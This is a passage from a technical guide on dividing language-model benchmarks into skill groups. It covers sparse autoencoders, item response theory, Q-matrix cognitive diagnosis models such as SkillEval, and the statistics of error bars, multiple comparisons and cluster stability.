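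Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether concepts reveal information that is hard to extract from raw activations. They trained simple classifiers on 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. On 14 of the tasks, a classifier that used concepts scored best on the validation data, but including such classifiers among the candidates slightly lowered average performance on the test data. Concepts gave no consistent advantage with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels either. This weakens the claim that sparse autoencoders find the model's true building blocks. Sparse autoencoders may still be useful for exploring unlabelled prompts, which these tests didn't cover because all the classifiers learned from labelled examples.

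Choosing a better autoencoder is difficult too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six tests from the standard suite for comparing autoencoders. Two were so unreliable that their scores could fall as training progressed. Most of the others couldn't reliably distinguish between similar autoencoders. The most reliable test was based on the classification tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, on which autoencoders do no better than simpler methods.

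### When the extra cost is worthwhile

Written skill labels are the better starting point for most evaluators. They are easier to check, and none of these studies shows that groups based on internal signals better predict language models' results on a set of unseen prompts.

KCluster is worth trying on a few hundred or a few thousand short questions in a uniform format, especially before any model has answered them. It processes every pair of questions in both orders, which takes about 400,000 calculations for the 630 questions of the 2022 course and 115 million for the ScienceQA questions. An evaluator with a larger collection could calculate congruity only for pairs whose embeddings are close together, though this could miss pairs that share a skill but not a subject.

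Sparse autoencoders take much less compute to run. If a suitable one already exists, it adds only a few per cent to the compute needed to process the prompts. Most of the effort goes into sorting through thousands of concepts, many of them irrelevant. A language model classified only 5% of Llama's concepts as relevant to WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, and 35% as relevant to the benchmark with the highest share. This sorting is most worthwhile for finding topics that a benchmark omits, because a search of the prompts can confirm each omission. Confirming a suspected weakness in a model requires new prompts, with controls such as English names in the logic puzzle.

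Loss histories are practical mainly for developers who already save many versions of a model during training and can test the prompts on each.

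## Estimating a model's ability on each skill

A model's average on a group can be low because the prompts are hard, or because they also need other skills that the model lacks. Psychometricians, who design and analyse tests for people, have worked on both problems for decades. They estimate the difficulty of the prompts and the abilities of the solvers together, from the same result matrix.

### Item response theory

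The basic formula of item response theory (IRT) gives each model one ability θ and each prompt a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*:

P(correct) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*).

If two prompts have a discrimination of 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of solving the one with difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of solving the one with difficulty 2. If their discrimination is 3, the chances are 95% and 5%, so the prompts separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. A model that solves half of a hard set of prompts gets a higher ability estimate than one that solves half of an easy set.

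As in the Bradley-Terry model, only differences matter, so the scale has no natural zero. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the scale has no natural unit either. The analyst has to fix both, commonly by giving the tested models an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 0 then means average for that collection of models, and the same model could get a different number in another collection.

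A single ability value can't describe models with different strengths. In the invented result matrix, A solves P2 and P3 while B fails them, and B solves P4 and P5 while A fails them. If each model had only one ability value, the model with the higher value would be more likely to solve each prompt.

### Several abilities and the Q-matrix

Multidimensional IRT gives each model several abilities. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) uses this form to evaluate programs that detect AI-written text:

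P(correct) = σ(Σ *a*ₖ(θₖ − *b*ₖ)), summed over the abilities *k*.

Each *a*ₖ measures how much the prompt depends on ability *k*. Because the formula adds the terms, a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another.

As in factor analysis, the estimated abilities have no names, and different sets of them can fit the results equally well. Take P3, the population density question, and P4, the symbol for tungsten, and set all difficulties to 0:

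| | Solution 1 | Solution 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities of model A | 2, −1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Abilities of model B | −1, 2 | 0.5, −1.5 |
| Discriminations of P3 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Discriminations of P4 | 0, 1 | 1, −1 |

In both solutions, A's sum is 2 on P3 and −1 on P4, so A has an 88% chance of answering P3 correctly and a 27% chance on P4. B's chances are the reverse. Because both solutions give the same chances, no test results could show which one is right. In the first, the two abilities are calculation and recall. In the second, they are a model's overall level and how much better it is at calculation than at recall.

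The Q-matrix settles the matter by recording which skills each prompt needs:

| | Calculation | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| P3 | 1 | 0 |
| P4 | 0 | 1 |

A zero in the Q-matrix forces the corresponding discrimination to be zero. Solution 2 breaks this rule because it makes P3 depend on both abilities. Solution 1 satisfies the rule, so its first ability is calculation and its second is recall. The Q-matrix can only identify the abilities this way if some prompts need one skill without the other. If both prompts needed both skills, it would contain only ones and would not rule out any solution.

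Shang and colleagues instead use mathematical constraints, such as requiring the questions' values on each dimension to average zero. These constraints narrow the possible solutions but don't link any dimension to a skill.

### Cognitive diagnosis

Cognitive diagnosis models are statistical models built on the Q-matrix. Many of them treat each skill as something a solver either has or lacks. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) traces the Q-matrix to Tatsuoka's 1983 work and argues that building it by hand, usually with experts, has been the main obstacle to using these models widely.

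The best-known version is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". *Assessing the Performance of Diagnostic Classification Models in Small Sample Contexts* (Oka and Okada, 2021) gives its formula alongside several alternatives. A solver with every required skill succeeds with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the prompt's slip rate. Any other solver succeeds with probability *g*, the prompt's guess rate. If P2 has a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 20%, models with both balancing and unit conversion solve it 90% of the time, and all other models solve it 20% of the time. A related model, DINO, requires only one of the listed skills.

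A version between these extremes multiplies the chance of success by a separate penalty for each missing skill. It fits the results on the book-trading puzzle described earlier. Models with both skills solved the puzzle 74% of the time, and the results for models with only one skill imply penalties of about 0.45 and 0.30. Models with neither skill should then succeed 0.74 × 0.45 × 0.30 ≈ 10% of the time, which matches the observed rate.

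DINA can't distinguish every pair of skills. *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification in Q-matrix based Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2013) analyses the problem of skills that appear only in combination with others. If every prompt that needs balancing equations also needs unit conversion, a model that can only balance equations gets the same results as one that can do neither.

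### How SkillEval builds a profile

Arda and colleagues combine automatic skill labels with a neural form of cognitive diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini receives each prompt with the names of its benchmark and subtask, and lists two to four skills. Each label must name a mental process and a subject, as in "tracking object locations across sequential room transfers". The instructions forbid vague labels, such as "logical reasoning", and labels that would fit more than 15% of a benchmark's prompts.

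Bottom-up merging reduces the 13,276 different labels to 100 groups, which become the skills. A prompt gets a 1 in the Q-matrix for every group that contains at least one of its labels. Prompts have 2.9 labels on average but only about 1.5 skills, because several of a prompt's labels often fall into the same group.

Some groups are broader than their names. The "quadratic formula" group has 451 prompts, and at least one doesn't require the formula: finding the greatest value of (*a* + *b*)/*a* when *a* and *b* lie in given ranges.

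The network then predicts each result:

P(correct) = σ(*f*(α(**θ** − **d**) ⊙ **q**)).

Here **θ** lists the model's mastery of the 100 skills, **d** lists the prompt's difficulty on each skill, and α is the prompt's discrimination. All of these numbers lie between 0 and 1. The prompt's row of the Q-matrix is **q**, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, which removes the skills the prompt doesn't need. With three skills instead of 100 and a discrimination of 0.8, the input for P2 might look like this:

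| | Unit conversion | Balancing equations | Recalling symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's mastery | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Prompt's difficulty | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Mastery minus difficulty | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Q-matrix | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input to *f* | −0.08 | 0.40 | 0 |

The function *f* is a three-layer neural network that turns the inputs into a single number. It has no negative weights, so higher mastery cannot lower the predicted chance of success. The network learns how skills combine, whereas DINA assumes that a prompt requires all of its skills. But all prompts share the same network, so it has limited ability to treat one prompt as needing both of its skills and another as needing either.

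SkillEval calculates difficulty and discrimination from the prompt's embedding **e**:

α = σ(**w** · **e** + *b*) and **d** = σ(**We** + **b**).

Training adjusts the weights **w** and **W** and the constants *b* and **b**, which are the same for all prompts. The formulas can therefore estimate the difficulty of a prompt that no model has answered.

### Correct labels and stable profiles

Three people with master's degrees in engineering judged whether each of 780 prompts needed the skill SkillEval had assigned to it. A majority accepted 83.6% of the assignments, and the annotators' average pairwise kappa was 0.715. By this measure, roughly one label in six was wrong, even though the annotators saw skill names that had been revised to be more descriptive. The check doesn't cover skills that the labels missed.

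Arda and colleagues also trained SkillEval five times from different random starts. For each skill, the 3,811 models' scores in one run correlated with their scores in another at 0.96 on average. For IRTNet, a neural form of IRT with 232 to 1,024 unnamed dimensions, the correlations were close to zero. Rotating one run's dimensions to match another's as closely as possible raised the correlations only to between 0.10 and 0.43, and the largest version had the lowest.

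An evaluator couldn't report IRTNet's individual dimensions as skills, because they would change with every training run. SkillEval's Q-matrix keeps its dimensions the same across runs, but this stability doesn't show that its skills are real. The profiles would probably still be stable if many of the Q-matrix's labels were wrong.

### What the profiles predict

On unseen prompts, SkillEval had an AUC of 72.2%, compared with 75.4% for the best version of IRTNet. Arda and colleagues expected this gap, because IRTNet can use all its dimensions on every prompt while SkillEval can use only the skills in the Q-matrix. The number of groups made little difference, as the AUC stayed between 71.6% and 72.1% with 50 to 500 groups.

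SkillEval was better than IRTNet at comparing models within a benchmark. The researchers averaged each model's predicted chances of success over the unseen prompts and correlated these averages with the models' actual scores. On MATH, the correlation was 0.977 for SkillEval and 0.852 for IRTNet. On IFEval, it was 0.966 for SkillEval and 0.718 for IRTNet. When the researchers pooled all five benchmarks, IRTNet was slightly ahead, at 0.993 to SkillEval's 0.989, because its errors on different benchmarks largely cancelled out.

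These correlations are less impressive than they look, because a model's score on the old MATH prompts would probably also predict its score on new ones very well. It matters more whether the profile adds anything to the scores an evaluator already has.

Arda and colleagues tested this with **partial correlations**. For each of 41 skills, they took the models' estimated mastery and their accuracy on unseen prompts, removed what a simpler score could explain from both, and correlated what was left. As a comparison, they shuffled which unseen prompts belonged to which skill within each benchmark:

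| Score removed | Remaining correlation | With shuffled skills |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the 5 benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | not reported |

The first row shows that much of what a profile adds to overall accuracy is information about which benchmarks a model is good at. The second shows that the skills also capture some differences within benchmarks. In the third, almost none of the gain remains, so a table of accuracies on the benchmarks' own subtasks contains nearly the same information. This is not very surprising, because GPT-4o-mini was given the subtask's name when it labelled each prompt. SkillEval's skills would be more valuable for a benchmark that has no useful subtasks.

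### Choosing a model for each prompt

Arda and colleagues used the predictions to choose one of all 3,811 models for each of 1,905 unseen prompts. The chosen models answered 65.7% of the prompts correctly, compared with 61.6% for the strongest single model and 63.1% for models chosen with IRTNet. A much simpler method, which picks the model with the best record on the ten most similar prompts, reached 62.1%. The simple method was better at choosing ten models of which at least one answered correctly.

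More than half of SkillEval's lead over the strongest single model came from MATH, where accuracy rose from 37.5% to 54.2%. Choosing a model for each prompt by skill may not have been necessary for this. One-ability IRT, which chooses the same model for every prompt, chose one that solved 53.0% of the MATH prompts. Using whichever of these two models did better on each benchmark would have given about 64.1% overall. That choice benefits from hindsight, but it suggests that most of the gain came from knowing which model suits which benchmark.

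The researchers also used the predictions to send each prompt to the cheapest model with a predicted chance of success above 80%. This gave 99.9% of the strongest model's accuracy at a quarter of its computing cost.

Routing failed on an unfamiliar kind of benchmark. The researchers left all results from IFEval and from MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, out of the training data. On MuSR, routing scored 47.0%, about the same as the strongest single model's 46.7%. On IFEval it scored only 41.0%, below the 43.7% from picking models at random and the strongest model's 73.1%. The researchers advise including the target kind of benchmark in the training data.

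### Testing a new model with few prompts

Arda and colleagues estimate a new model's profile without retraining the network. They start from the average profile of 3,048 other models and adjust it to fit the new model's answers. They also use correlations between skills, so an answer to a prompt that tests one skill also shifts the estimates for related skills.

**Adaptive testing** chooses each prompt on the basis of the answers so far. SkillEval picks the prompt with the highest value of

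*p*(1 − *p*) × number of skills,

where *p* is the predicted chance of success. A prompt with two skills scores 0.50 if the chance is 50% and 0.18 if it is 90%, because a nearly certain result would reveal little.

The researchers tested this on 200 new models. The table shows the average error in predicting their scores on the five benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Answers from the new model | Random prompts | Adaptive prompts | Counting correct answers |
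|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 6.1 | 21.7 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| 500 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

Twenty well-chosen prompts were as useful as 100 random ones. With 500 answers, however, counting the correct ones for each benchmark was almost as accurate.

Fitting a profile to a new model hardly helped to predict which prompts it would solve. The average profile, which is the same for every model, gave an AUC of 68.2%, and a profile fitted to all 7,618 available answers gave 69.3%. SkillEval's success on unseen prompts therefore comes mostly from estimating which prompts are hard for models in general, and very little from estimating a particular model's strengths and weaknesses.

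### Reading the profiles

The profiles show some expected differences. Arda and colleagues compared 81 base models with versions trained to follow instructions. Mastery differed significantly on 14 of the 100 skills and improved on 11 of those, mostly skills in following instructions.

Of the 55 models that had mastered counting problems about dice, 52 had also mastered divisibility rules for factorials, a skill that 167 models had mastered in total. This doesn't show that divisibility is a prerequisite for the dice problems, because a rarer skill will tend to produce this pattern with any more common skill it correlates with. The researchers don't claim that one skill must come first. They found 304 such links between skills, and only 29 links appeared at all three of the mastery thresholds they tried.

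### Text-informed diagnosis

SkillEval keeps its Q-matrix fixed, so the results can't correct a wrong label. In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) treat the labels as a first guess. They apply DINA to the hardest level of MATH. After removing prompts and models with less than 5% correct answers, they had 903 prompts and 2,765 models.

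The method embeds each question together with its solution and merges similar prompts into 28 groups of at least ten. A penalty discourages merging prompts from different MATH subjects. Gemini 3 Pro names the skill for each group. The resulting reference Q-matrix assigns exactly one skill to each prompt.

With 28 skills, there are 2²⁸, or about 268 million, possible profiles, too many to check one by one. The algorithm instead updates each model's mastery of one skill at a time, then each entry of the Q-matrix, and then the slip and guess rates, and repeats. It decides whether a prompt needs a skill by calculating

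log-odds = evidence from the results + log(*r*/(1 − *r*)).

Here *r* is 0.9 if the reference Q-matrix lists the skill and 0.1 if it doesn't, so the reference adds or subtracts about 2.2. The evidence is a sum over all 2,765 models, so an average contribution of only 0.001 per model would total about 2.8 and outweigh the reference. The text therefore provides a starting point and names for the skills, but the results can easily override it.

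Some corrections are sensible. For a prompt about the smallest distance between a curve and the origin, the reference listed only finding the range of a function, and the algorithm added solving equations, which the solution requires. Others make little sense, such as adding "game theory with integers" to a prompt about the sum of the odd numbers between 500 and 700, an addition that Liu and colleagues themselves call noise.

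The researchers tested the algorithm on data simulated with DINA. In the hardest conditions, with 30 skills, 1,000 prompts and slip and guess rates of 30%, it correctly identified whether a model had mastered a skill about 98% of the time, but it got the complete skill profile right for only about 60% of models. Because DINA generated the data, these results don't show whether it describes language models well. On the real MATH prompts, models credited with every required skill still failed about half the time, and the average guess rate was 15%.

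Liu and colleagues report no test on unseen prompts. Their main check compares models' average mastery across skills with their accuracy, and the rank correlation is 0.96. This supports the overall level of each model's profile but not the differences between skills, because a profile with the same value for every skill could pass the same check.

### An expert-supervised Q-matrix

*Beyond Scores*, by Zhang and colleagues, relies more on human experts, who revise the list of 35 mathematical abilities, then spot-check 10% of the language model's labels and correct the full set when they find a systematic error. The researchers then fit a neural network much like SkillEval's to the results of 41 models on three sets of mathematics questions.

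For unseen prompts, the method sets every difficulty to 0.5 and every discrimination to 1, so its predictions for a given model differ between prompts only when the labels differ. In mathematics, the average AUC for individual models ranged from 77% to 89%. The AUC was 77% in chemistry, 79% in physics and 78% in computer science.

The paper compares these figures with 50% for a one-ability IRT model, but this comparison is uninformative because that model's AUC has to be 50%. When all prompts are treated as equally difficult, a single ability gives every unseen prompt the same prediction, as a plain average does. A better baseline would predict each result from all models' average accuracy on prompts with the same labels. It would show how much of the AUC comes from labels that mark hard prompts and how much from differences between models. SkillEval's results suggest that the labels' link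 to difficulty could account for much of it.

The Q-matrix has gaps despite expert review. It lists the ability to carry out algorithms or computational steps accurately for none of the 2,599 mathematics questions, which can't be right, but lists "synthesis and evaluation" for about 60% of them.

Nineteen abilities had more than ten questions in each of the three sets. For 14 of these, the models' estimated abilities had rank correlations above 0.5 between every pair of sets. But the 41 models range from tiny open ones to GPT-5.1, so differences in general ability alone would produce similar correlations.

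Using only 41 models may also limit the method. Oka and Okada simulated tests with 20 to 160 people and got poor estimates of slip and guess rates, although several estimation methods classified the people about equally well. Zhang and colleagues use a different statistical model, but they also estimate each prompt's difficulty from few results.

### How errors in the Q-matrix spread

A missing skill makes a prompt look unreliable. Suppose P2 needs balancing and unit conversion, with a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 20%, but the Q-matrix lists only balancing. If half of the models that can balance equations can also convert units, the models with the listed skill will solve P2

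0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%

of the time. The slip rate appears to be 45% instead of 10%. *Applying GenAI to Optimize Q-Matrix Construction for Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment in EFL* describes the same effect in tests of English as a foreign language. The algorithm may also explain some of the failures by concluding that models can't balance equations when they can.

Listing an unnecessary skill instead inflates the estimated guess rate. Suppose the Q-matrix wrongly adds recall to P3, which needs only calculation. Models that can calculate but not recall now count as lacking a required skill, yet they still solve P3 90% of the time. If they make up a third of the models counted as lacking a required skill, and the rest solve P3 20% of the time, the estimated guess rate is 43% rather than 20%. The algorithm may also credit some of the models that can't recall with that skill because they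 solved P3.

A wrong mastery estimate then affects the predictions for every other prompt that needs the skill. *Examining DIF in the Context of CDMs When the Q-Matrix Is Misspecified* cites research in which omitting skills mainly reduced accuracy for the groups of test-takers connected with those skills. Overall accuracy fell little because those groups were small, so high overall accuracy can hide serious errors on one skill. In SkillEval, random labeling errors should partly cancel out in a group of several hundred prompts, but one or two wrong labels can matter a lot in its many groups of fewer than ten.

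### Correcting the Q-matrix with results

An evaluator can use the results to find a missing skill. For P2, they could take the models that can balance equations, as judged from other prompts, and divide them by whether they can convert units. If the models that can convert units solve P2 90% of the time and the others 20%, the prompt almost certainly needs unit conversion or something closely related. *Learning Item-Attribute Relationship in Q-Matrix Based Diagnostic Classification Models* (2011) proves that, under certain conditions, an evaluator with enough results can recover the whole Q-matrix for DINA. *Comparison among cognitive diagnostic models for the TIMSS 2007 fourth grade mathematics* describes several methods for finding and replacing individual wrong entries.

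However, a change that fits the results may make no sense. In *The Development of an Instrument for Longitudinal Learning Diagnosis*, a statistical check of three parallel school tests suggested adding several skills to the question "Which number minus 7 is equal to −10?" and its counterparts. Experts rejected the change because the question plainly didn't involve the extra skills. Solvers who have one skill tend to have related ones, so the data can support adding a skill that the prompt doesn't need.

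Results can also help choose between complete Q-matrices. *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which language models labeled the misconceptions behind 26 questions about heat and temperature. The researchers then fitted each resulting Q-matrix to the answers of about 614 students. The best one, from GPT-5, had an AUC of 78.0%, compared with 71.7% for the experts' matrix. Part of this lead may be luck, since it was the best of dozens of versions. The researchers caution that a better fit doesn't prove the labels are valid.

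An evaluator should therefore use the results to flag suspicious labels, then reread those prompts before changing any labels. The results used for these corrections can't also serve as an independent test of the profile, so the evaluator needs to hold out some models and prompts until the Q-matrix is final.

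## Choosing the number of groups and checking that they are real

An evaluator can divide the same benchmark into ten groups or five hundred. Narrower groups describe skills more precisely, but they usually contain fewer prompts, so luck affects their scores more. Moayeri and colleagues required at least 100 prompts per group, which left 278 groups before merging, and they call that minimum arbitrary. Lowering it would add groups, often more specific ones, with less reliable scores.

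### Error bars for a group

If a model answers a share *p* of *n* prompts correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. For 70% accuracy on 100 prompts, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points, so the margin is about 9 points either way.

| Prompts in the group | Margin at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|
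| 10 | ±28 points |
| 25 | ±18 points |
| 100 | ±9 points |
| 400 | ±4.5 points |
| 1,600 | ±2.2 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts. The formula is only a rough guide for the smallest groups.

It also assumes that the prompts are independent, which is wrong if several questions are about the same passage. Suppose a group has 100 questions, five on each of 20 passages, and a model gets either all five right or all five wrong on each passage. The group then contains only 20 independent results, and the margin is 20 points instead of 9. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such cases. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, handles them by resampling whole passages instead of single questions.

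### Comparing two models on many groups

If two models answer the same prompts, a **paired comparison** gives a smaller margin than treating their scores as unrelated. Suppose they answer 100 prompts as follows:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 60 | 16 |
| A wrong | 4 | 20 |

Model A scores 76% and model B 64%. Treating the scores as independent gives a difference of 12 ± 12.6 points, which could be chance. But the models had the same result on 80 of the 100 prompts, so the gap comes entirely from the other 20, of which only A got 16 right and only B got 4 right. The standard error of the paired difference is √(16 + 4 − (16 − 4)²/100)/100 ≈ 4.3 points, which gives a difference of 12 ± 8.4 points.

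Detecting small gaps still takes many prompts. If two models disagree on a fifth of the prompts, an evaluator needs about 630 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points.

As in the search for weak nodes, repeated tests produce false alarms. If two models were equally good at every skill, comparing them on 278 groups at the 5% level would still produce about 14 false differences (278 × 0.05). These would tend to occur together, because one prompt can belong to several groups.

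The largest gap would typically be about three standard errors. For groups of 100 prompts, that is about 13 points if the models disagree on 20% of them and 19 points if they disagree on 40%. An 18-point gap would therefore be larger than expected at 20% disagreement, but not at 40%.

With the Bonferroni correction, a difference counts as significant only if its *p*-value is below 0.05/278 ≈ 0.00018. In the example above, the gap would have to be at least about 16 points, so the 12-point gap would no longer count. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/278, the next with 0.05/277, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value that is not below its threshold.

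Both methods limit the chance of reporting even one false difference. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false differences among those reported. It finds the largest *i* for which the *i*th smallest *p*-value is at most 0.05 × *i*/278, then reports the differences with the *i* smallest *p*-values. If it reports 30 differences, an evaluator should expect no more than one or two to be false. This suits a search for possible weaknesses that the evaluator will check again on new prompts. The evalci library applies either Holm's method or Benjamini-Hochberg to every comparison, including those the user doesn't plan to report.

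Correcting for multiple comparisons can change the conclusions a lot. When Arda and colleagues compared base and instruction-trained models, average mastery rose by more than 0.01 on 38 skills and fell by more than 0.01 on 36, but only 14 differences were significant after a Bonferroni correction.

### Pooling small groups

**Pooling** moves a group's score towards the model's overall accuracy, and moves small groups the most:

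pooled score = (correct answers + *k* × overall accuracy) / (*n* + *k*).

If overall accuracy is 70% and *k* is 20, the estimate for a group with 4 correct answers out of 10 rises from 40% to 60%. The estimate for a group with 80 correct out of 200 rises only to 43%. *k* should be large if the groups' true accuracies differ little. Arda and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this adjustment when they start a new model from the average profile.

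Pooling makes extreme scores in small groups less misleading, but it also makes real weaknesses in those groups look milder. An evaluator should therefore report the number of prompts in each group beside its pooled score.

Comparing ten models two at a time takes 45 tests for each group. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead fits one statistical model to all the scores, with the paired test as a special case.

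### A documented search for the right number

Most researchers barely explain how they chose the number of groups. An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) describe their search for the right number in detail in *STaD*. Their method splits a problem into steps, gives a model the answers to the first few, and measures how much help it needs to finish. They had to group the steps by skill to report which skills cause failures.

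They clustered the problems by bottom-up merging and took the most central problem from each cluster. GPT-OSS-120B then wrote a list of skills based on these representative problems and assigned each step to a skill, or to "other" if none fitted. The researchers tried 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 representative problems with lists of 5, 10, 20 and 40 skills, which makes 20 combinations for each benchmark. They judged each combination on four criteria:

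- **Coverage** is better when fewer steps end up in "other". On ToT Arithmetic, a benchmark of calculations with dates and times, lists longer than 20 skills brought little improvement.
- **Balance** is the entropy of the list, −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the share of steps assigned to skill *k*. Four equally common skills have an entropy of 1.39. If one of them takes 97% of the steps and the others 1% each, it is 0.17. On ToT Arithmetic, balance worsened as the list grew, because many skills were rarely used.
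- **Overlap** is the similarity between the skills' embeddings. On ToT Arithmetic, three of the five lists with 40 skills had a noticeable number of near-duplicates.
- **Detail** is whether the skills are too broad or too specific, which the researchers judged from examples.

One example asks how many half-hour meeting slots two people have in common:

| Step | 5 skills | 10 skills | 20 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
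| Find when both are free | Duration arithmetic | Scheduling slot enumeration | Intersection of time intervals |
| Find the possible slots | Duration arithmetic | Scheduling slot enumeration | Slot counting |
| Count them | Duration arithmetic | Scheduling slot enumeration | Slot counting |
| Format the answer | Structured reporting | Scheduling slot enumeration | Structured output |

The table shortens some names. With 10 skills, even formatting the answer was labeled as scheduling, so a longer list isn't always more precise. With 20, finding a shared free period and counting the slots in it had separate labels.

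An and colleagues chose 20 skills for ToT Arithmetic, 20 for a set of hard competition problems, and 40 for the grade-school problems of GSM8K, with 40 representative problems for each benchmark. GSM8K is the easiest of the three, but it needed the longest list because its problems use arithmetic in many ways.

The four criteria can conflict, and the researchers weighed them by judgment. None of them uses model results, so a list could do well on all four without separating problems that different models find hard.

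### Rules based on geometry

Automatic rules such as the silhouette score are quicker, but they depend only on distances between embeddings. The **elbow rule** adds up the squared distances from each point to the centre of its group, plots the total against the number of groups, and picks the number where the curve bends.

The earlier example had four labels at positions 1, 2, 5 and 9. The smallest possible totals for one, two, three and four groups are 38.75, 8.5, 0.5 and 0. The curve bends most sharply at two, so the elbow rule chooses two groups. But the best division into two puts population density with element symbols. Its total is 8.5, compared with 8.67 for the division into calculation and recall, so the elbow rule leads to the same mistake as the silhouette score.

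Different rules can also give very different numbers of groups. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) applied several rules to one collection of language models' responses. One rule gave 42 groups, or 44 with longer embeddings, while two others gave 5 and 4. *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering* (2025) suggests 16 to 22 groups as a good compromise for a set of short texts, but that range may not suit a benchmark with a different mix of skills.

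Small errors in the number of groups may matter little. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) used texts with known categories and set the number of groups 10% or 20% too high or too low. This had only a minor effect on how well the groups matched the categories.

The best number of groups also depends on their purpose. Arda and colleagues predicted single results about equally well with 50 to 500 groups, but their accuracy in choosing a model for each prompt rose from 64.0% with 50 groups to 67.6% with 500. They used 100 because a person can read that many names. An evaluator who uses model results to choose the number should test the final groups on other prompts, because the best of several settings will look slightly better than it is.

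Another option is to run the clustering with different numbers of groups and keep only the groups that appear in several runs. *SkillRet* (2026) did this with K-means on 17,810 skills written for AI agents. The researchers drafted categories from the groups they kept, and experts refined the draft into 18 narrow categories within six broad ones.

### What each check establishes

1. **The labels are relevant.** People checked this for the skill-slices and SkillEval. A relevant label can still be too vague to form a useful group.
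2. **People would group the prompts the same way.** Tian and colleagues tested this for SkillVerse. But prompts that look alike to people may be hard for different models.
3. **A rerun gives the same groups.** If it doesn't, the groups depend partly on chance.
4. **Another labelling or embedding model gives the same groups.** This makes it less likely that the groups reflect one model's habits.
5. **Models behave consistently within a group.** This is the only one of the five checks that uses the results of the models being evaluated, so it matters most for comparing them.

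### Rerunning the method

Labels vary somewhat even when the same model labels the same prompts with the same instructions. Arda and colleagues labelled 2,470 prompts twice in this way, at the setting meant to minimise randomness. The two sets of labels shared 73% of all the words that appeared in either set. When the model also read a worked solution, the overlap with labels written from the question alone was only 37%. Some of these differences are harmless rewording, which clustering can remove.

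Groups that a language model forms directly can be much less stable. *AgentGrad* (2026) had a model group the same pieces of written feedback five times. The adjusted Rand index between runs, where 1 means identical groupings, averaged 0.515 on one benchmark and 0.412 on another.

Broad themes are more stable than exact groups. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) built a list of features that distinguish two models' reasoning five times, each from a different random start. The runs produced 93 features in total, and most themes appeared in at least four of the five runs.

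Clustering embeddings may make the groups more consistent between runs. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) compared two ways of building categories for software engineering. The embedding-based method's results generally varied less between runs, which the paper attributes to that method making fewer calls to a language model.

A stable method can still be wrong. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), which examined the themes that leading models find in customer feedback, warns that "repeatability can preserve a systematic error". For example, a model that always mislabels unit conversion as algebra would pass a stability check.

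### Changing the model, wording or embedding

The effect of changing the labelling model depends on how much of the grouping that model does. *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026) kept a set of clusters fixed and had two other models rename them and sort them into broader types. The new types closely matched the original ones, with adjusted Rand indices of 0.86 and 0.81. This is some evidence that the naming step is robust to the choice of model, but keeping the clusters fixed limited how much the results could differ.

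Models disagree more when they judge texts from scratch. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026), seven models scored company earnings calls on 13 qualities, such as clarity and uncertainty, and the rank correlation between models averaged only 0.52. Averaging the models' scores made the rankings more stable for most qualities, but score levels still depended on which models were included.

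A newer model isn't necessarily a better labeller. *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (2026) compares several models on a reading test with a validated expert Q-matrix. Agreement with the experts varied substantially and was lower for newer versions. For questions about heat and temperature, Zhang and colleagues found that cloud-hosted models matched the experts much better than locally run ones. They add that a mismatch can also reflect a misconception the experts missed.

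An and colleagues tested whether their conclusions, and not just their labels, held when they replaced GPT-OSS-120B with Claude Opus 4.6. They again listed the five most common causes of failure for each of six models, and on average 3.7 of the five stayed the same. The counts were less stable. For one model, the number of failures attributed to combining unit conversion with arithmetic on durations fell from 54 to 29.

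Rewording the instructions can change labels too. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) had a model judge whether AI could affect each of 1,000 work tasks, then repeated the test with three reworded prompts. The yes-or-no labels matched the originals 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of the time. *Summaries as Centroids* found almost no change across five versions of its prompt, but its model only summarised clusters of bank customers' questions.

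None of these studies varies the labelling model, the wording and the embedding together and then compares the resulting groups of benchmark prompts. Arda and colleagues leave such a test to future work, but an evaluator can run a small version on a few hundred prompts. The baseline should be the agreement between two identical runs. If that index is 0.5 and it falls to 0.45 with a different labelling model, changing the model added little disagreement.

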